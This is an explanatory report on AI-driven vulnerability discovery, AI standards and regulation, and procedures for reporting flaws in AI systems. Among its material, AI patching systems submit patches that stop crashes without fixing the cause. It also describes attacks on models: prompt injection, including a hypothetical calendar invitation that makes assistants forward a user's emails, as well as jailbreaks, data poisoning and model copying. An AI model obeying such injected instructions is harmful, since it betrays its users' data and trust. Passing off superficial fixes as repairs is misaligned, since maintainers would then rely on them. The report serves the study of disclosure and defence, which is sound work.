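Ordinary software is easier to test in that a crash is usually obvious. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43 (68%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. A year earlier, the semifinal systems had found 37% and fixed 25%.

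The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later counted 25 in ten projects, 12 of them with patches. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but they had access to the organisers' records and are frank about the failures. Much of the difference in scores arose because some systems crashed or ran out of disk space.

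They also found that 16% and 21% of the patches submitted by the two highest-scoring teams were incorrect. Zhang and colleagues separately tried two simpler patching programs, and experts rejected 38% and 46% of the patches that had passed every automatic check. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and one made an image program produce the wrong colours at the edges. Someone who understands the software therefore still has to read each patch.

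### Project Glasswing and the backlog

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The project began with about 50 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. In June Anthropic announced about 150 more, all of which had to meet security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

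By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outsiders could not check most of them, because publishing the details would have endangered users. Mozilla did report fixing 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and published more detailed figures for them:

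| Open-source flaws, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model, at any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, fixed | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking, so the finding that 90.6% of checked flaws were real does not rest on Anthropic's judgment alone. The figure of 530 reports is less certain, because only the model had rated the severity of some. Anthropic said that many reports were still within the usual 90 days before disclosure and that it might have missed some fixes. But it also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

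The backlog of unfixed findings grew between September and November 2026. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in Anthropic's figures. By November the totals were 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works. VulnCheck also found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

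*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the low number of fixes as the main result. The 217 fixes were 0.6% of the 37,966 findings, but this is a harsh measure because Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public. The fixes were about 3% of those, down from about 7% of the findings on its public list in September, so by either measure flaws were being found faster than they were fixed.

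Maintainers did not always agree that a reported flaw was a vulnerability. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. This is only one project, but it suggests that the high confirmation rate in May does not hold for every batch of reports. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it attributed to Anthropic. Defenders may have acted in time, or attackers may have had little use for the rest.

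The people who receive these reports are often volunteers. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* described a list of 23 critical projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers. One of the programs in DARPA's contest was libxml2, a component of many operating systems. Its original maintainer stepped down in September 2025 after years of work for little income. Companies can repair their own code faster. Anthropic reported that customers using a publicly available model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they did not have to wait for volunteers.

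InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarised Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can work out how to exploit a flaw from public clues about it. Keeping the details secret until a fix is ready then protects users less than it used to, so projects need to release fixes faster.

### Daybreak and the dispute over access

OpenAI's Daybreak initiative tries to give maintainers finished work instead of more reports. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the initiative's open-source programme, in which security engineers check the AI's findings before maintainers see them and help to write the fixes. More than 30 projects agreed to take part. Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner in the programme and the runner-up in DARPA's contest, published the first week's results in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). It reported hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed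 code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects. These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 217, because a proposed change is not yet a fix.

OpenAI restricts its most advanced cyber capabilities too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* describes a scheme with verification, monitoring and additional safeguards. OpenAI also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. Local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers could register interest in it.

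Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It argued that giving defenders access first would let them repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. Critics doubt that the model is so exceptional. A source quoted in the discussion under Schneier's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) flatly denies that it finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic accepts that publicly available models can find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. If the critics are right, the restriction keeps little from attackers, while defenders who are not partners go without a useful tool. Another objection, from the 2018 workshop, is that central control over a capability concentrates power. In this case, a private company decides whose software gets attention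 first.

In May, Anthropic expected many other companies to develop similarly capable models soon. Its restriction could therefore only allow more time for repairs, and that time protects users only where maintainers finish the repairs and people install them.

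## Standards for best practice, 2017 to 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each made their own rules for checking the software flaws their models found and reporting them to maintainers. A standard would give every company the same written rules. Work on international AI standards began in 2017, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up a joint committee. By late 2026 companies could follow published standards for managing their AI work and securing their systems, but none of the main ones set a minimum level of safety for frontier models.

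### From draft to legal force

ISO and IEC work through national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, which nominate experts. Many of these experts work for companies with an interest in the subject. The experts write a draft, the national bodies comment on it and vote, and the experts revise it. To pass, a draft needs two-thirds of the votes of the countries taking part in the committee's work, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. The process usually takes several years.

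The finished standard is voluntary, but buyers and legislators can give companies reasons to follow it. A government department can refuse to buy from suppliers that lack a certificate. A private customer can write the standard into a contract, which puts a supplier in breach if it stops following it. Legislators can reward compliance. Colorado's AI law of 2024, as first passed, gave companies a defence if they had found and corrected a violation themselves and followed a recognised framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or the framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

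In negligence cases, courts ask how much care a reasonable company would have taken. Lawyers can cite a standard as evidence, but it doesn't decide the case. In the 1932 T.J. Hooper case, an American appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the crew had no working radio to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. By the same reasoning, a developer could follow its industry's usual practice and still lose if a judge thought the whole industry careless.

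### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls its AI work. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. To meet the standard, it would have to:

1. decide which products and departments the management system covers, adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities;
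2. list the risks, such as unfair rankings, and judge each one against criteria that the company sets itself;
3. choose measures against those risks, compare them with the 38 controls in the standard's annex, and give reasons for leaving any out;
4. assess how the software could affect applicants and society;
5. keep records, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct whatever has gone wrong.

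The company can then hire a certification body. Its auditors read the documents first, then interview staff and examine samples of records to see whether people follow the written procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

The certificate means that the company's management system met the requirements at the time of the audit. Auditors check that the company has a procedure for testing its software and follows it, but they don't have to test the software themselves. Companies set their own criteria, so two vendors could both earn the certificate even if one accepts an error rate that the other would reject. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate. This is some evidence about how Anthropic organises its work, but it is not a safety rating for any Claude model.

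One reason for certifying the process is technical. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) explains that engineers can check ordinary software one component at a time, but for most machine-learning systems they have to rely on tests, which leave gaps. Many AI standards therefore concentrate on governance, transparency and human control and stay vague on technical specifications. Pouget and Zuhdi contrast them with an EU specification for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV, which sets the number of experiments, who should administer the test and the thresholds it must exceed. A comparable specification for a general-purpose chatbot would need agreement on what to measure and what score is good enough.

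### The NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, which is free and voluntary to use, in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions. For job-ranking software, for example, "govern" would cover who is responsible for it, "map" would cover who uses it and whom it could harm, "measure" would include testing it for unfair rankings, and "manage" would mean deciding what to do about the results. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, with suggested actions for 12 risks.

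The NIST framework overlaps heavily with ISO/IEC 42001. However, ISO/IEC 42001 consists of requirements that an auditor can check one by one, while the NIST framework describes desirable outcomes from which an organisation selects. NIST also issues no certificate, so a company that claims to "follow NIST" may have done a great deal or very little.

Neither document sets an acceptable level of risk. Pouget and Zuhdi found that the NIST framework and ISO's separate guidance on AI risk both require organisations to decide which risks are acceptable, but give them no meaningful guidance on how to decide.

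### How the EU uses standards

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits a few practices, and a 2026 amendment also banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers of generative AI must mark its output as AI-generated. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Developers of these models can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

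Most of the detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes two ways a system can qualify. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated by laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and border control. The job-ranking software would fall under Annex III.

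*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the EU borrowed its method from product safety law, whereas its earlier digital laws, such as the one on data protection, worked differently. The method has four steps:

1. The Act states what providers of high-risk systems must achieve. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research body, lists the subjects: risk management, data quality, logging, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The wording is broad. People must be able to oversee a system "effectively", for example, but the Act leaves open what counts as effective.
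2. The European Commission asks two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the detail. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, adopts international standards where it can and writes European ones where it needs to, as CEN-CENELEC explains.
3. The Commission reviews each finished standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it submits a standard for listing in the EU's Official Journal only if the text accurately reflects the law.
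4. A provider that follows a listed standard gains a "presumption of conformity". Authorities assume that its system meets the legal requirements that the standard covers, unless they find evidence to the contrary.

A provider may choose not to follow the standards, but it then has to show in some other way that it complies. For biometric systems, it must also bring in an approved outside body to assess the system, unless it applies the listed standards in full, in which case it may do the assessment itself.

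An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act requires providers to protect other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality management system required by Article 17 of the Act. That system must include procedures for testing, data management and reporting serious incidents.

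### One listed standard and a later deadline

CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (July 2026) that EN 18286 was the first published standard in support of the EU AI Act. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come. According to Digital Policy Alert, the presumption of conformity began only on 14 October, when the Commission's decision on the standard appeared in the Official Journal. For now, the standard mainly helps companies preparing early, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027.

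CEN and CENELEC had planned to finish the standards by August 2025, a year before the first high-risk duties were due to start, but postponed them to 2026, Adam Leon Smith reported in a newsletter. In October 2025 they adopted an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that the package also cut the number of stages before publication, and that several committee members had warned it could undermine consensus.

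Pouget and Zuhdi foresaw much of the difficulty in March 2024. The Joint Research Centre had examined eight promising AI standards and rated the maturity and detail of every one as middling or poor, so the committee had little to copy. AI also includes many technologies, and a test that suits a translation program may be useless for a self-driving car. The existing standard for safety-critical software recommends against using AI because AI components are so hard to verify.

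Fundamental rights caused another problem. Manufacturers normally grade each possible harm by severity and likelihood, then combine the two grades in a grid to see which risks they must reduce. The severity scale for a medical device might run from temporary discomfort to death. No accepted scale exists for violations of privacy or for discrimination, and the EU's Charter contains fifty rights. Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that the Commission could set thresholds itself. For instance, it might require further investigation when job-evaluation software consistently scores one group 20% lower than another, and choose a much lower threshold for software that controls access to medical care. Standard setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set such thresholds because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. These problems probably explain part of the delay, although reaching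 consensus among many countries is slow on any subject.

Industry wanted the law to wait for the standards. Bitkom's *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, from the German digital industry association, asked for another 24 months. Legislators granted less than that in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI:

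| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III would have begun. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up national authorities.

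If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant new date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A later date therefore exempts more systems. The Commission has also begun drafting interim guidelines in case the standards miss the 2027 deadline too, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

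### Security requirements and security levels

Standards for AI security have advanced faster, perhaps because computer security already had established practices to build on. ETSI, one of Europe's three official standards organisations, published EN 304 223 around the start of 2026. The standard grew out of a British government code of practice, and its 13 principles cover the design, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement of an AI system. They address ordinary security risks as well as attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will later read.

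EN 304 223 is a baseline for any organisation that builds or runs AI systems, so it sets the same requirements for a small firm's chatbot and a model that a foreign intelligence service might want to steal. ETSI wrote it independently of the European Commission's request for AI Act standards, which went to CEN and CENELEC.

The American research organisation RAND addressed theft in a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues, *Securing AI Model Weights*. A model's weights are its parameters, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The report describes 38 ways of stealing weights and proposes five security levels. A developer reaches a level if its defences would probably stop the attackers at that level:

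| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who spend limited effort on any one target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies in their highest-priority operations |

The recommended measures include keeping fewer copies of the weights, limiting how many people can access them and screening staff. Level 5 would require security technology that did not yet exist, as well as help from governments.

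RAND's levels let developers make the kind of checkable claim that Brundage and colleagues had asked for in 2020, although they are not a formal standard, since no committee voted on them. If a developer claims to have reached level 3, for example, others can ask what would happen if an employee tried to copy the weights. Experts still have to judge the answer, because a company that has noticed no thefts may have good defences or may have missed a skilled thief.

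### What experts consider best practice

Standards committees are supposed to write down good practice, so it matters whether experts agree on what that is. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, out of 92 invited. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks.) On average, the respondents agreed with each of 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. Several measures had 98% agreement, including risk assessment before deployment, outside audits of models and red teaming.

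Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked a harder question. They wanted to know whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce particular risks if providers of large general-purpose models adopted it. The four areas were disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The 76 respondents could also mark a measure as technically infeasible, but at least 91% considered each one feasible. Agreement varied by area for the eight measures that did best overall:

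| Measure | Lowest agreement in any area | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of incidents and sharing of security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70% | 86% |
| Third-party audits of models before deployment | 62% | 87% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing procedure | 63% | 83% |
| Protection of whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |
| Governance structures focused on risk | 59% | 79% |
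| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or deployment | 51% | 78% |

In at least one area, 38% of respondents did not agree that audits would effectively reduce the risk. Agreement on audits looks much weaker here than the 98% in 2023, but the questions differ. An expert may think that companies should generally commission audits and still doubt that an audit would do much about, say, harm to elections.

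Both surveys collected opinions, and neither tested whether a measure works. Uuk and colleagues selected measures that could plausibly reduce risk and that experts had recommended for similar risks, which made agreement likely. They also asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised them. Late standards and missing national authorities put those conditions in doubt. Only six of their respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, which Uuk and colleagues acknowledge is too few. The two surveys are also not fully independent, since Noemi Dreksler co-authored both.

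Still, the results are useful for deciding what to standardise first. Experts broadly support outside audits, but a standards committee would have to decide how much access auditors need and when a model should fail an audit.

### Immature science, large firms and public choices

Standards written now could lock in today's poor methods. Companies might keep running an outdated test because it earns them a certificate, even after researchers have found a better test. Standards bodies partly guard against this by reviewing standards periodically. Where much remains uncertain, they can also publish a technical specification first, as ISO and IEC planned to do for AI in safety-related functions. Another option is to require a process and leave the choice of tests open, but that makes it harder for an inspector to tell whether a company has done enough. In Europe, the lack of detailed standards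 has so far caused more visible problems than outdated standards have.

Another complaint is that standards favour large firms, which can afford to send experts to committee meetings for years and to hire compliance staff. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations, including the AI companies Mistral and Helsing, about how companies, especially start-ups and smaller firms, were dealing with the planned standards. *Making digital regulation work* warns that European companies could fall behind without balanced standards and an inclusive process for writing them.

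But a vague law without standards may be worse for a small company, which would have to pay lawyers to guess what "appropriate" data or "effective" oversight means. Pouget and Zuhdi say the EU's data protection law hurt small and medium-sized firms disproportionately because it was unclear. Legislators can also lighten the requirements, as the Omnibus did when it extended a simplified form of quality management, previously available only to the smallest companies, to all small and medium-sized ones. This helps with the cost of compliance but doesn't help small firms take part in writing the standards.

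The most serious objection is that how much unfairness to accept in hiring software is a political question, and a committee full of company employees has no mandate to answer it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies. The group had questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency rules and the range of its experts, according to an inquiry document from the European Ombudsman. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

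Consumer and trade union representatives take part in the standards work alongside industry. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that experts from the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the European Trade Union Confederation attended the committee's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. The Commission also has to approve a standard before companies gain any legal benefit from it.

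These safeguards work only if someone makes the political decisions openly. The standard setters at CEN and CENELEC declined to set thresholds for fundamental rights. If the Commission doesn't set them either, each provider has to choose its own. Industry then has more discretion than a committee would give it, and the public sees less of how companies use that discretion. ANEC and the campaign group European Digital Rights have argued that such decisions belong in the democratic process. The Commission could make these decisions itself by writing "common specifications", its own technical rules.

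The texts of standards can also be difficult to access. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to disclose four harmonised standards on toy safety to two non-profit organisations, because such standards form part of EU law and the public has an interest in knowing the law. Standards bodies still fund themselves partly by selling standards, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18286 as a download after purchase.

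## Reporting flaws in AI systems, 2023 to 2026

EN 304 223, the European standard for AI security, requires organisations that develop or run AI systems to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, as Woolslayer explains in *Europe's New AI Security Standard*. Such a policy tells outsiders how to report a vulnerability and what the organisation will do with the report. Software companies have about thirty years of experience with this procedure, and AI companies adopted it from them. But it suits only some of the faults people find in AI models, and since 2023 researchers have been trying to adapt it.

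### Coordinated disclosure step by step

Suppose a researcher finds that a photo-editing program crashes when it opens a certain image, and that an attacker could use the crash to take over the computer. Coordinated disclosure would normally go like this:

1. The researcher reads the company's disclosure policy and privately sends it the image, with instructions for reproducing the crash. Good practice is to test only as far as necessary to prove the problem, and to leave other people's data alone.
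2. The company confirms that the report has arrived, repeats the steps and judges how serious the vulnerability is. Anthropic, for example, promises to acknowledge reports about its own systems within three business days.
3. The company's programmers write a fix and test it.
4. Meanwhile the researcher keeps the details confidential until an agreed deadline. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, give 90 days as the usual period.
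5. The company releases the fix, and the company or the researcher publishes a notice. It usually includes a number from CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so that customers can check whether they use an affected version.

If the company doesn't reply, the researcher can ask a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University for help, or publish once the deadline has passed. The threat of publication gives the company a reason to fix the flaw.

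### Why AI models don't fit the procedure

A bug in a photo-editing program can make it crash every time it opens a particular image, but a chatbot may answer a harmful request once and refuse it the next time. If a prompt gets a harmful answer in 10% of attempts, an employee checking the report who tries it three times has a 73% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

People also expect AI models to make some mistakes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, use the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use, but one that describes an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable.

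One flaw can also affect many companies. Boucher and colleagues found that a single invisible change to a text could mislead several commercial language systems. They reported the flaw to the companies but got little response, and most did not fix it at the time, according to Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*.

Repairs are also harder, because a company may have to retrain the model, add a filter or narrow what the product is for, and the behaviour can still return in the next version. The first CVE entry for a problem caused by a machine-learning model concerned an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. Attackers could copy the filter by collecting the scores it gave to many emails, and the remedy was to limit the information outsiders received. When a model runs on a company's own servers, users often can't tell which version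 they are using, and once the company has changed the model, nobody outside can reproduce the original fault.

Many faults in AI systems have nothing to do with security. The CVE catalogue covers weaknesses that harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hiring model can rank women lower than equally qualified men without harming any of these. The researchers who adapted the procedure therefore speak of "flaws" rather than vulnerabilities.

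### DEF CON and a procedure for disputed flaws

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, attacked several companies' language models at a public red-teaming event. Such events let many people test models for a few days, but anyone who finds a flaw later still needs somewhere to report it.

Cattell and colleagues proposed a permanent procedure in which the developer first publishes a detailed model card stating what the model is meant to do and its known limits. Any unexpected behaviour outside that description then counts as a flaw. In one of their examples, the developer promises in the model card that a program for detecting malicious files will miss no more than 10% of them.

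A user's report of one missed file doesn't contradict the card, but a report that the program missed 300 of 1,000 randomly chosen malicious files does. If the user instead picked the 1,000 files because they were known to be hard to detect, the company could reject the report on statistical grounds. The user could then appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators, who could ask the company for its own data and examine it confidentially. In ordinary software disclosure, someone whose report the company rejects can usually only go public.

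Because the company writes the card, it can avoid most reports by promising very little, for instance by declaring that its model has no protections. Cattell and colleagues would therefore add any use that becomes common enough, even if the company never intended it. This would only partly solve the problem, because at first each company would identify the common uses of its own model.

A second red-teaming event, at DEF CON in 2024, tested the procedure. Participants received model cards, had to support their reports with valid statistics, and could take disputes to an independent panel. The trial showed that people can follow the procedure at an organised event, but it is much less clear that a company would accept an unfavourable ruling about its main product.

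### Safe harbours for researchers

To find out whether a model's safeguards work, a researcher has to try to get past them, and most companies' terms of service forbid this. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Their paper omits most details to protect the researchers, so it is hard to judge how common such suspensions were. It describes one case, in which an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation.

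Researchers also worried about lawsuits. US anti-hacking law lets a company sue someone who exceeds their authorised access to a computer. OpenAI had already alleged in its legal dispute with the New York Times that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises:

- A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's disclosure policy, and to waive any terms of service that would forbid their research.
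- A technical safe harbour would be a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts, and to restore accounts suspended by mistake after a transparent appeal.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 supporting a proposed safe harbour for third-party AI research, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. OpenAI had extended its own safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal.

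An attacker could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what people do, which a court can examine afterwards, so it would not cover someone who misuses a finding. I find this convincing for lawsuits but less so for suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user will do with the results. For this reason, Longpre and colleagues also suggest that universities or non-profit organisations could vet researchers, give them access and take responsibility for any misuse.

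Companies can't promise researchers protection from criminal charges. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). In some jurisdictions, generating certain kinds of images is illegal whatever the purpose.

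HackerOne, which employs Woolslayer, runs disclosure programmes for other companies, so it has a commercial interest in such policies. In January 2026 it published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Customers that adopt it promise not to sue researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support them if someone else sues. The promise covers only AI systems that the customer owns or controls, so a researcher who tests a shop's chatbot might also need a promise from the developer of the underlying model.

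The terms still favour the companies. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues objected that Anthropic and Meta kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. In its May 2026 security policy, Anthropic still reserves that right, though it says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its rules.

### Which flaws companies accept and pay for

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and that only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Among model developers, only 8% had no channel. About 40% of all companies in the study ran a bounty programme.

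The policies that mentioned AI were far more likely to accept reports of some kinds of flaw than others. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

| Flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying of the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
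| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and preventing all of them may be impossible. Meta excluded problems that nobody can reproduce consistently. These reasons make sense for a programme that pays for each fixable bug. But Piao and colleagues examined 320 public incidents involving AI companies and found that most concerned harmful content and similar safety problems, which the policies were less likely to accept. Several companies still take reports of excluded problems through a separate form or email address.

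Of 33 programmes with public information on rewards for AI vulnerabilities, 20 paid the same as for ordinary vulnerabilities, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a separate bounty for safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. One category covers prompt injections that make someone else's AI agent leak data or do something harmful. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. This rule makes reports easier to confirm, but it would exclude an attack that succeeds one time in five. Such an attack could still do a lot of damage if the attacker sent it to a million people. OpenAI's announcement gave no reward figures, but Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* put the maximum at $7,500.

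Ordinary jailbreaks don't qualify for that programme either. OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of questions, but mainly where the answers could help someone make a biological weapon. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to invited testers of a safeguard it had not yet released. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000.

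OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten test questions on biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. The following spring, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same top prize for five questions. Researchers had to apply for all of these programmes or be invited, so someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak by accident can't just report it and expect to be paid.

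### FLARE-AI

By 2025 researchers had many places to report AI flaws but no common form. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) argued for better reporting by outsiders. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including forms from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, security coordinators such as CERT, and public databases of AI incidents, and built a new one. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

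They found large differences between the systems:

- Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports.
- Nine provided for public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations.
- OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while the form at MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI systems, had 53.
- Only two forms asked whether the researcher had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed to know this to decide what was urgent.

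People who report flaws want a short form, but the companies that receive the reports want details such as the exact model version and whether the user reached the model through a website or another company's product. FLARE-AI is designed to satisfy both. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only the questions relevant to the case.

It begins with yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it does involve such images, FLARE-AI doesn't accept the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime.

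In other cases FLARE-AI produces a report in a standard format that computers can read. The researcher can download the report or have FLARE-AI send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. By default FLARE-AI stores nothing centrally, which reduces the risk of attackers stealing a collection of reports of unrepaired flaws.

### One flaw, three developers

In a hypothetical case, a researcher discovers a new prompt injection in which instructions hidden in a calendar invitation make AI assistants from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forward the user's emails to a stranger. Forms for reporting such a flaw already exist.

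Without FLARE-AI, the researcher first has to find the right form at each company. OpenAI has one for security problems and another for harmful content, as well as its new safety bounty. Google divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts only three of them in its reward programme. The three companies' security forms have 17 or 18 required fields in total (four, eight or nine, and five), many of them nearly identical. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so a researcher who stops after the first form may leave the other two companies unaware of the flaw. The researcher can also ask CERT to coordinate, but its form has another 13 required fields.

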